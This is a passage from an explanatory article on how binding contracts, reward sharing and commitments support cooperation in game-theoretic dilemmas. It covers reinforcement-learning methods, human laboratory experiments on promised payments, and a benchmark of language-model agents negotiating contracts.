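Adding these gives 8 ≤ 4, which is impossible. Transfers that sum to zero can't fine both players at once, so no contract of this kind can support mutual cooperation.

The players can still do better than nothing. Suppose the row player pays the column player 1.5 whenever exactly one of them contributes. In the only equilibrium, the row player contributes alone and gets 0.5, while the column player gets 2.5. Their total is 3, so the missing information lowers it by 1.

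A contract may also reward the wrong thing. In Cleanup, a contract that paid for every shot of the cleaning beam would reward shots that missed the waste. Paying only for waste removed would avoid this, but somebody has to foresee the problem or let the agents discover it. A complete schedule of transfers also gets long quickly. In a game with 100 states and two agents with five actions each, it contains 2,500 separate payments.

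### Training agents to negotiate

Agents have trouble learning which contracts to sign. A contract's value depends on how everyone behaves under it, but the agents learn that behaviour only by playing under it. If they play badly at first, they may learn to refuse contracts that would have helped them later.

Haupt and colleagues address this with a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning. The agents first learn how to act under many contracts, then learn which contracts to propose and accept. The method borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to act well for many weightings of its goals. Here, each contract gives the agents a different set of rewards.

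A designer still has to choose how large the set of contracts should be. A larger set may contain a better contract, but it also gives the agents more to explore. Haupt and colleagues see this trade-off as the designer's main remaining problem, since the theory handles the agents' incentives.

They tested the method in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource. They report that contracts mitigate the dilemmas, but they present the results as learning curves without a table of final scores. The experiments therefore support the theorem's general direction more strongly than they support any precise estimate of how much contracts help in each environment.

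### Who gets the gains

Nothing in the theorem makes the division equal. The proposer makes a final offer, so she can keep everything that the contract adds. In four of the earlier games, the payoffs would be approximately:

| Game | No contract | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Coco value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Hot-dog vendors | 50, 100 | 140, 100 | 50, 190 | 95, 145 |
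| Irreversible move | 0, 0 | 18, 0 | 0, 18 | 9, 9 |
| Peace or harm | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 7, 1 |

(The vendors are the pair whose best total is 240.) A designer who decides which agent proposes therefore decides who gets the gains. Tossing a coin for the role would be more even-handed. Player 1's average payoff would then be

W/2 + (e₁ − e₂)/2,

which is the coco formula with the payoffs from the original game in place of the payoffs from threats. It matches the coco value in the first three games but gives each player 4 in the harm game. Someone who objects to paying for a threat that nobody would carry out might prefer this division, though it depends on which equilibrium the players expect after a refusal.

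The theorem relies on a single proposer, and Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample with two. Two proposers can fail to agree even in a simple bargaining game. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma name the payoff they want, and a contract takes effect only if the demands add up to 4 or less. If both demand 4, neither can gain by asking for less, so both can end up with 0.

The proposer also benefits because one refusal cancels the whole contract. In the earlier three-person public-good example, a proposer could keep almost all of the total of 12. Requiring unanimous consent avoids the problem that Paltseva and Ellingsen identified, but only if the other two can't make their own deal after one person refuses.

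### How much reward do agents have to share?

Willis and co-authors study a much simpler contract in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. Before the game starts, the players agree to give each other fixed shares of whatever they earn. This gives each player a stake in the others' rewards, and so a reason to help them.

Suppose each of n players keeps a share s and divides the rest equally among the others. Player i ends up with

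r′ᵢ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the total reward of the others).

The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share s of their own rewards that players can keep with cooperation still dominant for everyone, though at that limit they may be indifferent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Willis and co-authors use, defecting earns a player an extra 1, and cooperating gives the other player 3. A defector keeps s of the extra 1 but loses 1 − s of the other player's 3. The gain and loss are equal when s = 3(1 − s), which gives s = 3/4, so players can keep up to three quarters of their rewards.

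In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, they have to share more. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 and the other player loses 3, so s can be at most 3/5. A player who defects against a defector gains 1 and the other player loses 4, so s can be at most 4/5. The stricter limit, 3/5, applies. At that limit, a lone defector gets 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2, and the cooperator gets 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 1. These are the same payoffs as when each player promises the other 2 for cooperating, but now neither player can change the terms alone.

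Players can often keep more if they don't have to treat everyone alike. Let tᵢⱼ be the share of player i's reward that goes to player j. Willis and co-authors find the best shares with a linear program:

maximise z, subject to

- tᵢᵢ ≥ z for every player i,
- tᵢ₁ + tᵢ₂ + … + tᵢₙ = 1, with no share negative, and
- Σⱼ tⱼᵢ [rⱼ(i cooperates) − rⱼ(i defects)] ≥ 0 for every player i and every combination of the others' actions.

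The last condition means no player gains by defecting once everyone has shared their rewards. The largest possible z is the general self-interest level, the share that the player who gives up the most can keep.

The benefit of targeting depends on who gains from each player's cooperation. Suppose cooperating again costs a player 1 and produces a benefit of 3, which goes either to one neighbour or equally to all the others. The players can keep:

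| Who benefits | Number of players | With equal sharing | With the best shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neighbour | 3 | 60% | 75% |
| One neighbour | 10 | 25% | 75% |
| All the others | 3 | 60% | 60% |
| All the others | 10 | 25% | 25% |

When a player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, that neighbour can provide the whole incentive, and the number of other players doesn't matter. When the benefit is spread over everyone, each player gains only a little, so all of them have to give up most of their rewards.

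The number of conditions in the linear program grows exponentially with the number of players. With 17 players there are over a million conditions, and Willis and co-authors' solver took 86 seconds on a laptop. Each extra player roughly tripled the time. Their program covers only normal-form games, and they leave stochastic games for later work.

### Sharing enough and sharing fairly

The smallest transfers that make cooperation dominant don't necessarily divide the rewards fairly. Willis and co-authors triple player 1's payoffs in their Prisoner's Dilemma, so that mutual cooperation gives her 9 and player 2 only 3. (They also reduce one payoff very slightly to keep the game within their definition.) Each player can keep half of their own reward and give the other half away, which leaves both with 6. Player 1 needs to give only 1/18 of her reward to make player 2 cooperate, but if she kept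 the other 8/18 that she gives up, she would want to defect again.

Willis and co-authors suggest handing this excess to a "lawyer", who returns it only to players who cooperated. After mutual cooperation, the players would have 6 and 2, and the lawyer would have 4 to distribute. The players can agree in advance how to divide it. In one example, each gets 2, for final payoffs of 8 and 4.

They mention the coco value as a point two players could negotiate around, but don't calculate it. The highest total payoff in this game is 12. In the competitive part, both players defect and player 1 finishes 2 ahead, so her relative advantage is half of that, or 1. The coco values are therefore 7 and 5, and the lawyer could reach them by giving 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2.

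Players may also refuse a contract that would resolve their dilemma. In Chicken, defecting is the better choice only against a cooperator. A player who expects the other to cooperate without a contract expects to get 4 by defecting, but only 3 from mutual cooperation under the contract. As Willis and co-authors acknowledge, signing isn't rational for a player with that belief. If both players hold it, both refuse the contract and defect.

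### Commitments without payments

It isn't always practical to change agents' rewards. Zhu and colleagues designed a procedure in which agents make binding commitments to actions instead. In each period:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. The agents see all the proposals, and each decides whether to commit.
3. If everyone commits, they carry out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent acts freely.

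In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can safely commit to mutual cooperation because it can still defect if the other agent refuses. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with such commitments, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium and no other equilibrium is better for the players. But if one agent always refuses, the other gains nothing by committing, so the agents can also end up defecting.

Each agent learns what to propose, when to commit and how to act if the negotiation fails. A proposal affects the agent's reward partly by changing whether the others commit. Zhu and colleagues' method includes this effect in its updates, whereas ordinary learning algorithms treat the other agents as part of the environment. An agent without access to the others' policies uses estimates of them. LIO similarly includes a payment's effect on the recipient's learning in its updates.

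Zhu and colleagues tested their agents in one-shot, sequential and repeated dilemmas, and report that they learned faster and earned more than independent learners, agents with a mediator and agents that used contracts to transfer rewards. So a simpler procedure may be easier for learning agents to use, even though contracts with payments can reach the highest total reward in theory.

Without payments, however, nobody can compensate an agent for a loss. The vendors above can't commit to the plan that earns 240, because vendor 1 would get 40 instead of 50. Commitments to actions can replace payments only when the joint plan is good for everyone who has to agree to it.

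Lee and co-authors (2026) consider a proposer outside the game, a principal who decides which agents to recruit and what incentives to offer them, and who evaluates each design through multi-agent reinforcement learning. Earlier methods often assumed a fixed setting or did not account for how agents learn. The principal's contract must still be acceptable to the agents and give them a reason to act as intended, which makes a good contract hard to find.

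Each of these reinforcement-learning agents must be built for a particular negotiation procedure. Language-model agents can instead read the rules of a new procedure, and Tewolde and colleagues use this ability to compare contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation.

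## Do people and language-model agents cooperate more when they can promise payments?

In theory, binding promises of payment can lead to cooperation, but only if the players offer suitable amounts and respond to them as predicted. Economists have been testing this with people since the 1980s. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) summarises the earliest experiments, in which one person controlled a decision that affected two people, and the pair could agree on a side payment. The pairs generally reached an agreement. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because both players have to change what they do, so each needs a suitable promise from the other.

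### Promises in the laboratory

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, ran the first experiment with Varian's simpler scheme, in which each player names a sum to pay if the other cooperates. The game had these payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| **Row defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Against a cooperator, the row player gains 3 by defecting and the column player gains 4. The theory therefore predicts that the row player will promise 4 and the column player 3, just enough to make each willing to cooperate. If promises must be whole numbers, there is also an equilibrium with promises of 5 and 4, which make cooperating strictly dominant.

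In Andreoni and Varian's experiment, cooperation rose from 26% without promises of payment to about 50% with them. They considered this encouraging, although the theory predicts full cooperation. They also found some evidence that subjects' tastes for cooperation and equity may matter.

Charness and colleagues wanted to know which promises work best, so they chose three games in which many promises could support cooperation. Their subjects were 144 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in nine sessions of 16. The researchers preferred to recruit students with high grades or a mathematics or science major, who seemed more likely to find the predicted promises. Subjects played 25 rounds with changing, anonymous partners and earned an average of about $15 for the hour. They could make promises in six sessions but not in the other three, which served as a comparison.

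The payoffs in Game 1, in cents, were:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 40, 52 | 8, 60 |
| **Row defects** | 52, 8 | 28, 24 |

The row player gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator, so the column player has to promise at least 12. By the same reasoning, the row player has to promise at least 8. The theory also sets upper limits of 20 and 16, because anyone promising more could offer less and still get the other player to cooperate. If the row player promises 12 and the column player promises 16, the payoffs become:

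| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| **Row defects** | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Once players have made suitable promises, cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, but defecting is still the best reply to defection. Subjects therefore still had to trust each other to cooperate.

A sophisticated player could rule out mutual defection by reasoning that a column player who expected it would do better to promise 21 instead of 16. The larger promise would make cooperating dominant for the row player, so the column player would get at least 60 − 21 = 39, compared with 24 from mutual defection. Charness and colleagues doubted that many subjects would reason this far.

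The results were as follows:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without promises | 16% | 18% | 11% |
| Cooperation with promises | 54% | 68% | 43% |
| Pairs whose promises were in the predicted range | 42% | 49% | 67% |
| Mutual cooperation after promises in that range | 54% | 60% | 29% |

Cooperation was three to four times as common when subjects could make promises. Just over half of pairs made promises in the predicted range, but these often did not lead to mutual cooperation, especially in Game 3. Part of the reason may be that mutual cooperation adds only 20 cents to the pair's total in Game 3, compared with 40 in the other two games. The argument that rules out mutual defection also fails in Game 3 unless one of the promises is above 16, and in more than three quarters of the pairs in the predicted range, neither promise was.

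Experience made little difference to how subjects responded to promises. When Charness and colleagues added the round number to their statistical analysis of cooperation, their conclusions stayed the same, and most of the effects of experience were not significant. The analysis covers only rounds in which the promises made mutual cooperation an equilibrium, so it doesn't show whether subjects got better at choosing promises.

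### Which promises worked

In Game 1, the minimum promise of 12 leaves the row player indifferent between cooperating and defecting if the other player cooperates. Across the three games, cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when both promises exceeded the minimum than when at least one only just met it. Charness and colleagues compare a minimum promise to a zero offer in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting a zero offer costs the recipient nothing and punishes the proposer.

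Promising slightly more than the minimum could be enough to get cooperation. In Game 2, where both minimums were 8, both players promised 9 in 27 cases and both cooperated in 23 of them. The corresponding promises in Game 1 were 9 and 13, which no pair chose. Equal promises may have been easier for players to find.

Each extra cent a subject was offered also raised her probability of cooperating by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The amount she had promised to pay had no significant effect on her choice, as the theory predicts.

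Promises of the same size were the most successful, even though the payments cancel if both players cooperate. The table shows how often both players cooperated after making promises in the predicted range, grouped by how the promises affected the gap between their payoffs from mutual cooperation:

| Effect of the promises on the gap | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal promises) | 77% | 67% | 35% |
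| Narrower gap | 52% | 61% | 32% |
| Wider gap | 40% | 47% | 23% |

Promises that narrowed the gap between the players' payoffs made a subject more likely to cooperate, but only if that subject gained from the narrower gap. If subjects had mainly wanted equal payoffs, these promises should have worked best, whoever gained. Charness and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect a self-serving form of fairness. However, subjects chose their own promises, so the pairs that made equal promises may have been more cooperative to begin with.

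### Comparing the promises with the coco division

These experiments were not designed to test the coco value, but it is easy to calculate for each game:

| Game | Payoffs from mutual cooperation | Coco value | Net payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Varian | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | None |
| Charness and colleagues, Game 1 | 40, 52 | 48, 44 | 8 to the row player |
| Charness and colleagues, Game 2 | 32, 52 | 40, 44 | 8 to the row player |
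| Charness and colleagues, Game 3 | 44, 36 | 42, 38 | 2 to the column player |

In Andreoni and Varian's game, the row player is predicted to pay 4 and receive 3, which makes the final payoffs 5 and 8, whereas the coco division is 6 and 7. They differ because the promises depend on how much each player gains by defecting, while the coco value depends on who could finish ahead if the players competed for the higher payoff.

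The coco division would narrow the payoff gap in all three of the other games. Of the 632 pairs of promises in the predicted range, 358 narrowed the gap, 170 widened it and 104 left it unchanged. Most pairs therefore moved money in the same direction as the coco division would, but this is weak evidence for the coco value, because any preference for more equal payoffs would have the same effect. The most successful promises were equal in size and so moved no money.

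Game 2 also shows that separate promises can make a particular division hard to reach. The only promises in the predicted range that produce a net payment of 8 are 8 from the row player and 16 from the column player. The row player's promise is then the bare minimum, which tended to discourage cooperation. A contract with a fixed payment on signing would avoid this problem, but these subjects had to choose their promises simultaneously, without discussion.

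### Language models that write contracts

Tewolde and colleagues tested language-model agents in four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.
- **Public goods game:** Three players each decide whether to contribute 1 to a fund, which grows by half and is then split equally among them.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5, with the same bonus and penalty of 2 as in the luggage example.
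- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest more money with another, who simultaneously decides whether to share the returns.

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral labels instead of names like "cooperate". The models could still recognise the games. In one published response, Gemini identified a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs.

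Each model played with every combination of the others, and with copies of itself, under several arrangements:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round and can see their new partner's recent history. In a more detailed version, they can also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
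- **Mediator:** Players can let a mediator choose for them. The mediator's plan is public and depends on how many players delegate. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate but defect if only one does.
- **Contract:** Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

The agents design their own contracts. Each agent proposes a contract that assigns a whole number to every action. A player who takes an action receives that amount from the others if the number is positive, or pays it to them if the number is negative. The agents then see all the proposals and vote for as many as they like. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs. Finally, they play the game.

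In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating becomes strictly dominant if each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. A lone defector would then get 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator would get 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from mutual defection. If both players cooperate, the payments cancel.

### What the models did

Without any of these arrangements, almost all the models defected almost all the time. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model, which contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game but cooperated about half the time in the other games. Earlier work had found that models trained to reason cooperate less than others, but Tewolde and colleagues found that the newer models without reasoning defected too.

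The next table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved on average. A score of 0% means they earned no more than they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone cooperated. The reputation column is for the simpler version.

| Game | No arrangement | Repetition | Reputation | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 83% | 84% |
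| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 67% | 71% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 81% | 78% |
| **Average** | **7%** | **59%** | **32%** | **70%** | **80%** |

Contracts had the highest average, mainly because of the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they did no better than a mediator, and in the Trust game, repetition and a mediator each did slightly better than contracts. Each combination of models played only three times, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

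Reputation was much less effective than repetition, and giving agents the more detailed histories lowered the average to 23%. In a different game, Martin Dufwenberg and co-authors found the opposite pattern in people in 2001. Their subjects tended to give more when their giving couldn't be repaid directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler version of reputation, the models' average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the probability of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a higher probability should make a good reputation more valuable.

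Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned the most. After 1,000 steps, the average under repetition, mediators and contracts was at least 99% of the gain from full cooperation. Without any arrangement, it fell to 2% because users abandoned the more cooperative models.

The advantage of contracts over mediators also disappeared in this simulation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator but had less trouble following contracts, so mediators worked just as well once these two models became rare. Payments may therefore matter less with more capable models, at least in games like these, where mutual cooperation benefits everyone without compensation. All six models are from 2025 or earlier, so their relative scores will soon be out of date.

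The models' explanations suggest that they cooperated out of self-interest. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons the models gave, and the most common were maximising their own payoff and finding an equilibrium. This makes it more likely that the contracts worked by changing incentives rather than by prompting the models to be kind. However, a model's stated reasons may not match what determined its choice.

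### Why contracts sometimes failed

Some of the proposals offered too little. The smallest reward for cooperating that makes it at least weakly dominant varies a great deal between the games, and so did the models' success in finding one:

| Game | Smallest whole-number reward | Proposals that made cooperation weakly dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 1 | 94% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 81% |
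| Trust game | 10 | 83% for Claude, 50% to 67% for the other models |

The Trust game needs a large reward because the second player gains 10 by keeping the returns instead of sharing them. The models also had difficulty with the Traveler's Dilemma. A reward of 3 for naming the highest number is enough, but the agents have to compare it with three alternatives. In that game, Claude's proposals usually made cooperation an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

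Only one agent needs to propose a good contract, as long as the others vote for it. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and the agents were even more likely to sign the winning proposal. In the Trust game, the approval rate was below 70%, which may help explain why contracts did worse than repetition there.

Some models did much better than others in the games with contracts. Averaged over the four games, the version of Gemini without reasoning achieved 114% of the gain from full cooperation, while Claude achieved 56% and GPT-4o 45%. A contract in this format moves no money when everyone cooperates, so Gemini can have earned more than the full gain only when at least one player defected, either Gemini itself or another player who then had to pay it. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem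 that usually went away as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B became rarer.

Contracts can also complicate an easy problem. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, and neither gains by switching if the other hunts the stag, so they only need to coordinate. Out of a possible 5 points, the models averaged 3.7 without any arrangement, 4.3 with contracts and at least 4.7 with each of the other arrangements. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B still struggled with contracts, perhaps because they had more to think about.

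The benchmark can't show whether language models would agree on the coco division. In all four main games, mutual cooperation already gives each player their coco value (or the Harsanyi–Shapley value in the three-player game). The contract format also wouldn't allow a different division, since the payments cancel when everyone cooperates. A test would need a game like Charness and colleagues' Game 1 and contracts that allow a fixed payment from one player to the other.

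### Payments that the players can't refuse to make

Language models did better with contracts than students did with promises, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The students chose their promises separately, and even suitable promises usually left them with a reason to defect if they expected the other player to defect. The models could choose between complete contracts, many of which made cooperation the dominant strategy. The payoffs also differed, and the models had explicit instructions to maximise their own points.

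In both experiments, the experimenters enforced the payments. Charness and colleagues told their subjects that the promises were binding, and the benchmark's software added the payments to the models' scores automatically. Neither experiment therefore shows whether people or models would keep a promise that they could break. Repeating the games led the models to cooperate without enforcement, but they couldn't promise each other payments in those games.

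In both experiments, the players' actions also didn't change what they could do later. The students played 25 rounds, but every round began with the same payoffs, so they never had to decide how much to pay for an action that would make a later state better or worse. Tewolde and colleagues leave games in which actions affect later states to future work. They mention that Yocum and co-authors (2023) and Yan and co-authors (2024) had already tried contracts with language-model agents, including in dilemmas that unfold over time.

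In the laboratory, Casari and Cason (2012, *Explicit versus Implicit Contracts for Dividing the Benefits of Cooperation*) studied partnerships in which both people had to put in effort to produce a gain, which the stronger partner then controlled. Explicit contracts worked better than informal, implicit ones, although earlier experiments had found that informal agreements can be more efficient in other settings.
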